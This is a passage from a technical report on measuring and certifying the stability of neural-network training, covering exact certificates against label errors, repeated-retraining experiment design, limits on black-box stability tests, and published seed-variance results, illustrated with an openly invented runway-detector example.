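Intervals lose information about which combinations of weights can occur together. An exact method can keep this information by treating the whole training run as one optimisation problem, with yes/no variables for choices such as which label is wrong. In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues did this for a classifier with 10 weights, trained on 128 points over 14 batches, allowing for one wrong label. The bounds on the weights had a total width of 340 with intervals and 15 with the exact method. Computing the intervals took 2 seconds, while the exact method took 54 minutes.

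They checked the answer by flipping each of the 128 labels in turn and retraining, which is the simpler method for a single flip. Checking ten wrong labels this way would mean retraining on more than 200 trillion combinations.

Even exact limits on each weight leave the overall bound somewhat loose, because they allow combinations of weights that no data set produces. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this looseness by representing the data changes, the training and the test outputs in a single mixed-integer program. They obtained exact certificates for small linear models, again for one seed and data order.

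For decision trees on yes/no features, counting errors gives some guarantees. Suppose the best first split misclassifies 500 fewer training images than the runner-up. Replacing one image changes each count by at most one, so it reduces the lead by at most two, and the split stays the best after any 249 replacements. In the ten-image tree, the lead was one, and a single replacement reversed it. Later splits see fewer images and often have smaller leads. In a branch of 40 images with a lead of three, two replacements could change the split.

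### What an applicant could submit now

If the runway company trains only the last layer on frozen features, it could submit a guarantee that at most 1% of the test outputs change, whichever 200 labels are wrong. The stability proof gives the same kind of guarantee, but this one would apply to the seed, data order and settings of the installed model. It would meet an acceptance level of 1% for labelling errors. If the program certified only 6,000 of the 10,000 test images, the result would be inconclusive, because the outputs for the other 4,000 might be just as stable.

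The company would need to choose the batch size carefully, because with batches of 50, allowing 200 wrong labels means that every label in every batch could be wrong, which would make the bound worthless. Using the full training set in each batch would limit the wrong labels to 1% at any step. For a penalised linear classifier trained until its loss reaches the minimum, the company should also calculate the bound from the stability proof, which doesn't widen with training time, and submit whichever bound is tighter. The interval method is more useful when training stops early or when the company trains two or three final layers.

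An assessor could fairly ask the company to repeat the calculation for several seeds, because LM-11 concerns the algorithm, and to account for rounding. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that their software doesn't round the limits outwards, although they expect the effect to be negligible.

None of these methods has produced a comparable certificate for a full-sized image network trained end to end. The company could still use influence scores to choose which images to examine and which to change in retraining experiments. It might ask experts to relabel the 200 highest-scoring images, then retrain without them and compare the result with that of removing 200 random images. If removing the high-scoring images changes far more outputs, the company has found data on which the detector depends heavily. If it doesn't, the scores may have picked the wrong images, so the result is not evidence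 that the algorithm is stable.

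## Measuring stability by training repeatedly

For a full-sized image network trained end to end, neither the stability theorems nor the interval methods give a useful guarantee, so the hypothetical runway company has to retrain its network and compare the results. Retraining can reveal a great deal about how the algorithm responds to a new seed, because the company can draw as many seeds as it likes. It reveals much less about how the algorithm would respond to images the company doesn't have, and it has been proved that no experiment can fully overcome this limitation.

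### One factor at a time, then all together

The company starts from a reference run with recorded data, seeds and hyperparameters. It then retrains the model many times, varying one factor while holding the others fixed, and tests every resulting model on the same images. It repeats this for each factor, and finally varies all the factors at once.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used this design on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. They examined five sources of randomness in training: the choice of data, augmentation, initial weights, dropout and data order. For each source, they trained 200 models, varying only that source. They trained another 200 with nothing varied to measure numerical noise. They also ran each of three hyperparameter search methods 20 times. The experiments used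 about eight years of GPU time.

Drawing new data caused the most variance in measured performance. New initial weights usually caused less than half as much variance, about the same as a new data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused on average about as much variance as new initial weights. A developer who tunes once and then varies only the seed therefore misses a source of variance of similar size.

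Whenever Bouthillier and colleagues drew a new training set, they tested the model on the examples left out of it, so the test set changed too. The variance they observed across these draws was close to what a simple binomial formula predicts from the size of the test set, so much of it may have come from changes in the test examples rather than in the models. The runway company should therefore use the same 10,000 test images for every model. It should also save every model's score on every image, so that it can calculate disagreement rates.

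### Changing the initial weights but not the data order

Training software often uses one random number generator for several purposes in turn. A new seed then changes the initial weights and the data order together. Even with the same seed, widening a layer can change the data order, because the initial weights use up more random numbers before the shuffling starts. The company can separate the factors like this:

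1. It gives the initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout a generator each, with separate seeds.
2. It writes out the data order before training. For thirty passes through 20,000 images, this is a list of 600,000 image numbers, which every run reads from the same file.
3. It calculates the augmentation of each image from the image's number and the number of the pass. If the loading programs drew from a shared generator instead, the augmentation could depend on which program happened to finish first.
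4. It records a checksum of the initial weights and another of the image numbers in each batch. If two runs differ only in their initial weights, the first checksum should differ and all the others should match.

To vary the data order alone, the company saves one set of initial weights, loads it at the start of every run and changes only the list.

### Runs that should be identical

The company measures nondeterminism by training several models with the same data, seeds and settings, using the software's normal mode, and counting the images on which the models disagree. It should also repeat the run in deterministic mode, where the models should match exactly. If they don't, some uncontrolled factor is still varying, and the company should identify it before interpreting any other experiment. It is also worth repeating the run on a second type of processor.

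The disagreement between identical runs is the baseline for every other experiment in normal mode. Suppose identical runs disagree on 0.5% of images and runs with different initial weights disagree on 0.6%. Rounding alone could then account for most of the second figure. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.6 would not isolate the effect of the initial weights, because training can amplify any early disturbance, as Kwok and colleagues found, and two disturbances together needn't have twice the effect of one. Varying one factor at a time is cleaner in deterministic mode, where identical runs don't disagree.

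### When the factors interact

An experiment with one factor can mislead if the company holds the others at only one setting. Suppose two sets of initial weights and two data orders give these error rates:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Weights B | 2.5% | 3.1% |

A company that fixed weights A would conclude that the data order makes no difference, but with weights B it would find a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

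The total variance of the four error rates is 0.0675 (in squared percentage points). It splits into three equal parts of 0.0225: one for the weights, one for the order and one for their interaction, the part their separate effects don't explain. Varying the order alone gives a variance of 0 with weights A and 0.09 with weights B. The average is 0.045, which is the order's own part plus the interaction. Varying the weights alone also gives 0.045 on average. These two averages add up to 0.09, more than the total, because both include the interaction. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise warn that their separate variances can't simply be added to get the total. If an algorithm amplifies every small disturbance, varying any one factor could produce almost the full variance, so four factors could appear to explain nearly 400% of it.

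*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) attributes many of the contradictory findings in its field to ignored interactions between factors. For example, researchers believed that language models learning a task from a few examples in the prompt were consistently sensitive to the order of those examples, but the sensitivity disappeared when others chose the examples carefully instead of at random.

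To remedy this, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) propose repeating the one-factor experiment at many settings of the other factors and averaging the spread (*On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*). When they trained text classifiers further on new data, they used 10 values of the factor at each of 100 settings, or 1,000 runs. Their results were stable with only 20 settings, and they advise using extra runs for more settings rather than more values. For the runway detector, 20 runs per factor could be split into four runs at each of five settings. That is far fewer than Pecher and colleagues used, but it keeps the company from relying on one unrepresentative setting.

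### How many runs

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very imprecise. If error rates across runs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and s is the estimate from k runs, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 2.70 and 19.02. The 95% confidence interval for σ is therefore s · √(9/19.02) to s · √(9/2.70), or about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

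| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| 200 | 0.91 to 1.11 |

Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution fitted their results well. It would not fit the results of an algorithm that occasionally fails outright, so the intervals in the table are wrong for such an algorithm.

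If the company wants to show that most retrained models pass, it can instead count passes, without assuming a distribution. Suppose 95% of retrained models pass. The chance that 59 independent runs all pass is then 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and it is lower if the true share is below 95%. So 59 passes in 59 runs support, at 95% confidence, the claim that at least 95% of retrained models pass. With one failure, the company needs 93 runs to support the same claim.

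| Share of retrained models that pass | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Ten passes in ten runs support only a share of at least 74%.

The company has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it plans 59 runs, sees one fail and then extends the experiment to 93, it has given itself two chances to succeed. An algorithm with a true pass rate of exactly 95% would pass that procedure 7.5% of the time, not 5%. Planning 59 runs is also risky for the company, because even an algorithm with a 99% pass rate has a 45% chance of at least one failure. That algorithm would be more likely to pass if the company planned 93 runs and allowed one failure.

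More runs don't help if they all share something that ought to vary. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over k runs as

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV

where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs, which comes from whatever they share. With ρ = 0.2, an average over 100 runs has a variance of 0.208V, slightly more than the 0.2V that five independent runs would give. In their experiments, researchers who varied only the initial weights could train 100 models and still know the average performance no better than from about two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search did much better on most tasks. It took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search each time.

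Comparing which image features the models rely on requires a separate sample-size calculation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that certifying the ranking of two features takes a number of retrained models proportional to (σ/Δ)², where Δ is the average difference in their importance and σ is the variation in that difference between runs. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of models needed.

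### What the disagreement rate predicts about the spread

Saving the output on every image gives the company a useful check. Let pᵢ be the share of training runs whose model gets test image i wrong. Two independent runs differ in correctness on that image if exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaged over N images, the disagreement in correctness is

d = (2/N) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

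The test error is the average of N terms, one per image, and the term for image i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the images flip between right and wrong independently of one another, the variances add up, so

variance of the test error = (1/N²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = d/(2N)

With d = 2% and N = 10,000, the variance is 0.000001 and the standard deviation is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Two runway detectors can disagree on 200 images while their error rates barely differ, because the disagreements mostly cancel out. With a million test images and the same disagreement rate, the standard deviation would be 0.01 percentage points, so a small spread in the error rate is not evidence that the models behave alike.

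If the spread is larger than d/(2N) predicts, images flip together and the runs differ systematically. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) tested the assumption that images flip independently by training 60,000 networks on small photographs for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the predicted standard deviation was 0.145 percentage points and the observed one was 0.149. After four passes, the predicted value was 0.22 and the observed one was 0.56, so the undertrained networks differed in quality. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance and taking the square root gives an estimate of the standard deviation due to these real differences, about 0.51 points after four passes.

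The company can also split the test images in half and check whether the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. Among the runs Jordan trained longest, they hardly did, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A company with such an algorithm would gain almost nothing by training many models and installing the one with the best test score.

For the runway detector, images might also flip together because consecutive frames from one landing are similar. If the test frames always flipped in groups of ten, the test set would contain only 1,000 independent cases, and a disagreement of 2% would imply a standard deviation of 0.32 points instead of 0.1. The company should rule this out, for example by keeping one frame per landing, before attributing the joint flips to the algorithm.

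The comparison also needs to allow for chance. With ten runs and a prediction of 0.1 points, an estimate above 0.137 occurs about one time in twenty even if the images flip independently. Estimating the disagreement rate d takes far fewer runs. If 400 of the 10,000 images flip like fair coins and the rest never change, ten runs estimate d to within about 0.03 percentage points of the true 2%.

### Invented results for the runway detector

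Suppose the runway company has finished designing its algorithm and fixes its acceptance levels in advance. Models may disagree on at most 2% of the test images after a new seed or labelling mistakes, and on at most 3% after a change of training flights. At least 95% of retrained models must meet every limit on errors, including those for haze and fog. The company trains 20 models for each single factor, as five settings with four runs at each, and then 93 models with everything varying. It gets these results:

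| What changes | Disagreement | Predicted standard deviation (points) | Observed standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in normal mode | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Data order | 1.6% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Initial weights | 1.7% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 200 labels flipped at random | 1.8% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Training flights drawn again at random | 2.6% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Everything | 2.8% | 0.12 | 0.23 |

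The average error rate is 2.5%, and every disagreement rate is within its limit. In the first four rows, the spread is about what independent flips would produce. The variances in the first five rows sum to 0.075, about 40% more than the 0.053 for everything together. This suggests that the factors interact, though the sum is uncertain with 20 runs per factor.

In the row for training flights, the observed spread is almost twice the prediction, and subtracting the variances leaves a real difference between models of about 0.18 points. The company sorts the errors by weather and finds that the models with the most errors learned from sets that happened to include few foggy flights. These models tend to fail on the same fog images. The overall error rate stays below 3% in all 93 of the final runs, but one model makes 91 errors on the 1,000 fog images, where the limit is 80. The plan allows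 one failure, so the company still meets its acceptance level. It has also learned that its detector depends on a small number of foggy flights, which it could not have learned from the pass count alone.

If each run takes six hours, the 193 runs would occupy eight graphics processors for about six days. A developer of a very large model could not train it anywhere near that many times.

The 93 runs support a claim about training sets drawn from the company's flights. An assessor will probably also want to know what would have happened if the company had flown a different campaign and collected images that aren't in its archive.

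### The limit that Kim and Barber proved

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked when experiments of this kind can establish stability without any assumptions. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if

P( |f_n(X) − f_{n−1}(X)| > ε ) ≤ δ

Here f_n is the model trained on n random examples, f_{n−1} is the model trained with the same seed on all but one of those examples, and X is a new random input. With δ = 5%, removing one training image may change a new image's score by more than ε at most 5% of the time.

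A black-box test can run the algorithm on any data the tester likes, as often as the tester likes, but the tester can't look at how the algorithm works. To be valid, the test may certify an unstable algorithm with a probability of at most α, whatever the algorithm and wherever the data come from. The power of the test is the probability that it certifies an algorithm that really is stable. Kim and Barber proved that every valid test satisfies

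power ≤ α · ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^κ

where δ* is the true probability of a shift larger than ε. The exponent κ is essentially the number of separate training sets of size n that the available data could fill.

The runway company has 30,000 labelled images, including the test set, and trains on 20,000, so κ is 1.5. With α and δ both at 5%, the power is at most 5.4%, even if removing an image never changes anything. Ignoring the algorithm and issuing a certificate at random 5% of the time would work almost as well.

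A simple test is often the best possible one. It splits the data into κ separate training sets, trains one model on each set and another on the same set minus one example, and counts how often the two models differ by more than ε on a new input. No resampling scheme can beat this test when κ is a whole number and small enough that the algorithm is certified only if the count is zero. To certify a perfectly stable algorithm every time at these levels, the company would need κ = 59, or 1.18 million labelled images. The 59 comes from the same calculation as before, but now every run needs entirely new data.

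The original theorem assumes that labels can take any value on a continuous scale, as in predicting a temperature. With only two labels, "runway" and "no runway", unlabelled images count towards κ as well. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to data of any kind and added a limit on computation:

power ≤ α · ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(B/n)

B is the total number of examples the tester feeds to the algorithm across all runs, so B/n is the number of full-sized training runs. With ten runs, the power is at most 8.4%, however many images the company owns. If the data can take only a limited number of values, a tester with too little data could in principle get around the data limit by trying every value. This is impossible in practice for images, because the number of possible greyscale pictures of even 100 by 100 pixels has more than 24,000 digits. An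 airline may be able to collect 1.18 million unlabelled images, but Luo and Barber leave open whether any test can make full use of them.

### One image that nobody has seen

The proof uses a hypothetical second algorithm that behaves exactly like the company's unless the training set contains a particular image. If it does, the second algorithm returns nonsense that changes completely whenever somebody removes any example. If this image turns up once in every 390,000 images, it is in about 5% of training sets of 20,000, which is just enough to make the second algorithm unstable.

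There is a 93% chance that the company's 30,000 images don't include it. Then every experiment gives the same result for both algorithms, because reshuffling or resampling the company's images can't produce the missing one. A valid test certifies the second algorithm at most 5% of the time, so it can certify the first at most 0.05/0.926 = 5.4% of the time, as the theorem states.

Luo and Barber prove the limit on computation in the same way, with seeds in place of images. If slightly more than 5% of seeds lead to nonsense, a company that tries ten seeds has about a 60% chance of drawing none of the bad ones. Dividing 0.05 by that chance gives the 8.4%.

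Training software can contain such a trap even if nobody put it there deliberately. If a corrupted image file has a pixel with an invalid value, the gradient can become undefined, and after one step so can every weight in the network. Ordinary retraining would not reveal this until the training data included such a file. A programmer who reads the code can see that the software doesn't check pixel values, and can add a check. The theorem doesn't cover evidence from reading the code, because it applies only to testers who can't look inside the algorithm.

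### Assumptions that avoid the limit

Knowing how the algorithm works is the most complete way around this limit. Kim and Barber mention nearest-neighbour methods and ridge regression, whose stability mathematicians have analysed directly. The runway company could add the penalised linear classifier on frozen features to that list. If it also trains the features on its own images, only the last step can be analysed this way, and Luo and Barber leave such partly known algorithms as a question for future work. Knowing only that the finished models are simple helps little. Kim and Barber proved that nearly the same limit holds for algorithms that always return a linear model, since how the algorithm picks the model is still unknown.

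The company can also narrow its claim to changes that it draws at random itself, such as seeds, label flips and selections from its own flights. A claim such as "at least 95% of retrainings on sets drawn from these flights meet the limits" needs only independent draws and enough computing time, and 93 runs with one failure support it. To claim that a new campaign would give similar results, the company also has to assume that the flights already collected are representative, and defend that assumption with other evidence, such as its records of airports, seasons and weather.

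Kim and Barber suggest a related change to the definition, in which the existing data stay fixed and only the next example is random. They think this weaker property may be easier to test, but leave the question open.

Training on fewer images raises κ. The company's 30,000 images would fill 60 separate sets of 500, enough to certify a very stable algorithm at that size. To apply the result to training on 20,000 images, the company would have to assume that the algorithm doesn't become less stable as the data set grows. This assumption is often plausible, but a network that learns very little from 500 images may be stable for the same reason as a classifier that always outputs "no runway".

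Another option is to modify an algorithm to make it stable instead of testing whether it is. *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization* (2026) modifies any algorithm by training it on many copies of the data with added noise, and derives a guarantee for the modified version. The guarantee improves with the number of copies, but it doesn't apply to the original algorithm.

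*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) establishes a similar limit for black-box tests of an algorithm's average performance, and finds that assuming the algorithm is stable doesn't remove it. This limit applies to the algorithm's results over training sets that nobody has collected, not to the error rate of the one detector that the company will install.

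## What repeated training has shown

Researchers have retrained real networks hundreds or thousands of times, mostly small image classifiers. Many studies used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, because training on it can take as little as half a minute. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, the same number as the invented runway company, so the company can compare its figures with the published ones.

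### Ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. He remarked that computer vision researchers would consider this difference significant, and sometimes enough to justify a publication. He then trained for twice as long with 500 seeds, and used 50 seeds on the much larger ImageNet dataset, where every run started from the same pretrained network. The table adds Jordan's 60,000 longer runs on CIFAR-10.

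| Experiment | Runs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Best minus worst (points) | Gap expected from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 1.82 | 1.8 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.2 |
| Jordan, CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 94.42% | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Picard, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

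The last column gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of that many draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Every observed gap is close to this average. Even 10,000 draws from a normal distribution can be expected to include values as extreme as the results from the seeds Picard called "black swans".

The gap between the best and worst runs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. If results are normally distributed, the gap averages about 3.1 standard deviations for ten runs and about 7.7 for 10,000. If the best and worst of only ten runs on CIFAR-10 differed by 1.8 points, the standard deviation would be around 0.6 points, more than twice what Picard found, and an assessor should ask why.

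### Real differences or a finite test set

The spread in accuracy that Picard observed between seeds could mean that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, as he concluded, or it could come from the limited size of the test set. He based his conclusion on the fact that accuracy stopped rising after about 25 passes through the data, but the spread didn't shrink with further training. A limited test set would also produce a constant spread. If test images flip between right and wrong independently of one another, an error rate of 9.3% on 10,000 images allows a standard deviation of up to 0.29 points, and Picard observed 0.20.

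Jordan split his test images in half and selected the quarter of his longest training runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average, so the limited test set explains nearly all of the spread among the longest runs. He also estimated that the true error rate, meaning the rate on an unlimited supply of similar images, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the test set. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, his estimate was 0.034 points.

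If the runway detector had an average error rate of 2.5% and varied this little, the 3% limit would be 15 standard deviations above that average, and a new seed would practically never push the true error rate past it. The company can't assume its detector varies so little, because Jordan's networks did differ in quality when he trained them for only four passes.

### How often ordinary models disagree

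Jordan relates the disagreement between runs to a property called class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. If the algorithm is calibrated, then among all the images that 70% of training runs classify as runways, 70% show runways.

More generally, let q be the share of runs that output "runway" for an image. A run picked at random can be wrong in two ways: it outputs "runway" when there is none, or "no runway" when there is one. For a calibrated algorithm, the probability of an error is

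(1 − q) · q + q · (1 − q) = 2q(1 − q)

Two runs also disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so averaged over all images, the disagreement rate equals the error rate e.

This lets the company forecast the spread before it retrains anything. If the runs don't differ in true quality, e can replace the disagreement rate in the earlier formula, which gives a standard deviation of √(e/2N) for the error on N test images. With an error rate of 2.5% and 10,000 images, that is 0.11 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups in every possible way. The predictions closely matched the observed spread, with an R² of 0.996.

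Real networks are only roughly calibrated. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how often repeated runs disagreed:

| Work | Network and data | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | small network, handwritten digits | 0.9% | 0.6% |
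| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BiT, a large pretrained network, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |

In these experiments the disagreement rate ranges from about half the error rate to slightly more than the error rate. The BiT networks disagreed least relative to their error rate, probably in part because they all started from the same pretrained weights. The invented runway detectors would be ordinary, since they have an error rate of 2.5% and a disagreement of 1.7% after a change of initial weights. A disagreement of 4% would be unusual, because any two detectors would then share only a fifth of their errors.

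*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) proposes comparing training runs by the network's scores rather than by the decisions that result from thresholding them.

### One bit of one weight

Summers and Dinneen varied each source of randomness separately. They trained ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 100 times for each row of this table, keeping everything else fixed:

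| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the software library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

For the last row, they picked a weight in the first layer at random and moved it to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the accuracies were almost equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. But networks that started one bit apart disagreed on as many images as networks with different seeds.

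Training amplifies any difference that reaches the weights, and by the end the size of the original difference hardly matters. The sources of randomness therefore don't each contribute a share of the variation. This amplification takes time, as Jordan found by repeating the experiment with 4,000 runs per condition. After one pass through the data, varying a single source gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying the initial weights, data order and augmentation together. After 64 passes, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying all three.

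The amplification may also explain why researchers have disagreed about how much the order of the data matters. Jordan lists two studies in which the order mattered less than the initial weights and one in which it mattered more. One of the first two used a learning rate below the best value. If the order of the images appears to make little difference, training may have been too short or too slow to amplify its effect.

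When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of a linear classifier's initial weights, no test output changed. This agrees with the theory for losses with only one minimum. Adding one hidden layer was enough to bring the instability back, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

### Hardware and software

The rounding in the table came from cuDNN, the library that carries out neural-network operations on Nvidia's processors. In one test, Summers and Dinneen found that its normal, nondeterministic mode changed the result of a single operation by 0.003%. Over a full training run, this nondeterminism was enough to make networks with identical seeds disagree on 10.5% of the test images. The deterministic mode removes the effect but makes the library's operations about 15% slower.

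Summers and Dinneen repeated their runs on a single type of processor, so their figures don't cover a move to another platform. A new processor that rounds differently would presumably have a similar effect, since a one-bit difference is enough to cause it. Jordan saw roughly the same amount of disagreement after changing only the numerical precision of the first training step. He also cites Zhuang and colleagues (2022), who studied deterministic tools as a way to limit such variation.

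By this standard, one of the invented results for the runway detector looks suspicious. Identical runs in normal mode disagreed on 0.5% of the images, while runs with new initial weights disagreed on 1.7%. In a fully trained network, the two figures should probably be closer. Even on the easy task of recognising handwritten digits, a one-bit change gave 0.30% disagreement and varying everything gave 0.56%. The company should check whether its software ran in normal mode and whether training stopped early.

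### When a small change stops mattering

Frankle and colleagues (2020) copied a network partway through training and trained the two copies with different data orders and augmentation. According to Kwok and colleagues, copies made after an early unstable period ended up in the same low-loss region. Kwok and colleagues located that period more precisely by training copies that differed only by one small change.

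On CIFAR-10, changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect than the same changes at the start. Halfway through, only a very large change, a tenth the size of the initial weights, still separated the two copies. For the runway detector, 0.5% of training would be 60 of its 12,000 steps, although the sensitive period could be longer or shorter on other data. Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the neurons of one network to match the other. This didn't bring the networks closer, so they had probably learned different functions.

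Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the randomness differ. The final accuracies appear to have varied almost as much as when the randomness differed from the start, and the variation fell only gradually as they kept the training identical for longer.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in two ways. Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything after it identical, while in Summers and Dinneen's experiment the random choices differed between runs until the end of training. Kwok and colleagues also measured the loss barrier, which doesn't show how many outputs changed.

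Jordan multiplied one initial weight of a network by 1.001 and trained both the original and the altered version for 128 passes. The two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. They disagreed less when he made the change later in training.

Fixing the random choices in only the first few passes would therefore not make the company's detector repeatable. If a power cut forces the company to resume training from a saved copy with a new data order, it should expect a noticeably different detector unless training was nearly complete.

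### One training example

Changing one person's record in the training data might change a decision about somebody else. A bank's model might refuse a loan only because a stranger's record was in the training data. Black and Fredrikson (2021) studied this effect under the name leave-one-out unfairness. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) describes their work as formalising how stable a model is when a single training point is included or removed.

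Retraining a deep network once without the stranger's record can't show whether that record affected the decision about the applicant. Jordan found that changing only the first batch of data produced about as much disagreement between the trained networks as changing a weight, so the retraining could reverse the decision even if the record has nothing to do with the applicant.

To find out whether the example itself is responsible, a developer has to train several models with it and several without. Suppose ten runway detectors trained with a certain photograph of a snow-covered runway all recognise a similar test image, but only five of ten trained without it do. If the photograph made no difference, all five failures would fall in the second group only 1.6% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the photograph matters if the developer chose the test image beforehand, but a developer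 who searched all 10,000 test images for such a pattern would probably find some by chance.

### Learning rates and failed runs

Jordan trained 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of 13 learning rates, doubling the rate each time from about 0.001 to 4. A rate of 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. At 1.0, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy rose from 0.148 to 0.168 points. The rise looks small because most of both figures is noise from the limited size of the test set. After removing it, Jordan estimated that the variance in true quality had increased fivefold, so its standard deviation had more than doubled.

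He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't cause real differences between runs. If so, a developer who tunes for accuracy will usually end up close to the point where instability begins. The evidence comes from one network and one data set, but it is a good reason for the company to test learning rates above its chosen value as well as below.

Some settings make training fail on many seeds. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) gives an example from networks that grow a picture on a grid, with each cell updating itself according to its neighbours. The experiment trained networks with either synchronous or asynchronous updates, using five seeds for each of two pictures. With synchronous updates, three of the ten runs passed the quality check, and in six the pattern died out. With asynchronous updates, all ten passed. If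 the type of update made no difference, all seven failures would fall in the synchronous group less than 0.2% of the time.

A developer who trained only once with synchronous updates would have had a 30% chance of success, and could not have told from that one run how unusual a success was.

### Equal on the test, different under stress

The spreads so far all come from test images that resemble the training images. D'Amour and colleagues also looked at images that don't. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks, differing only in the seed, on ImageNet, and 30 BiT networks from a single model pretrained on about 300 million images. They tested all of them on artificially corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

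| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation (points) | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |

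The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent changes in whether each of the 50,000 test images was classified correctly could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, so nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between the networks. ObjectNet was almost as hard for these networks, but the spread there was only 0.2 points, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the variation. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

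D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A runway detector that relies on edges and one that relies on threshold stripes could be two such models. If the data favour neither, the random seed may determine which one training produces.

They contrast this with faults that the data cause. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. Every retrained model would probably learn the same shortcut, since it improves accuracy on that data. For the runway company, a fault that appears in only some retrained detectors suggests underspecification. If all of them share it, the training images are the likelier cause. A shared fault would leave the disagreement rate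 low, so an analysis of disagreement alone would miss it.

### Retinal and skin images

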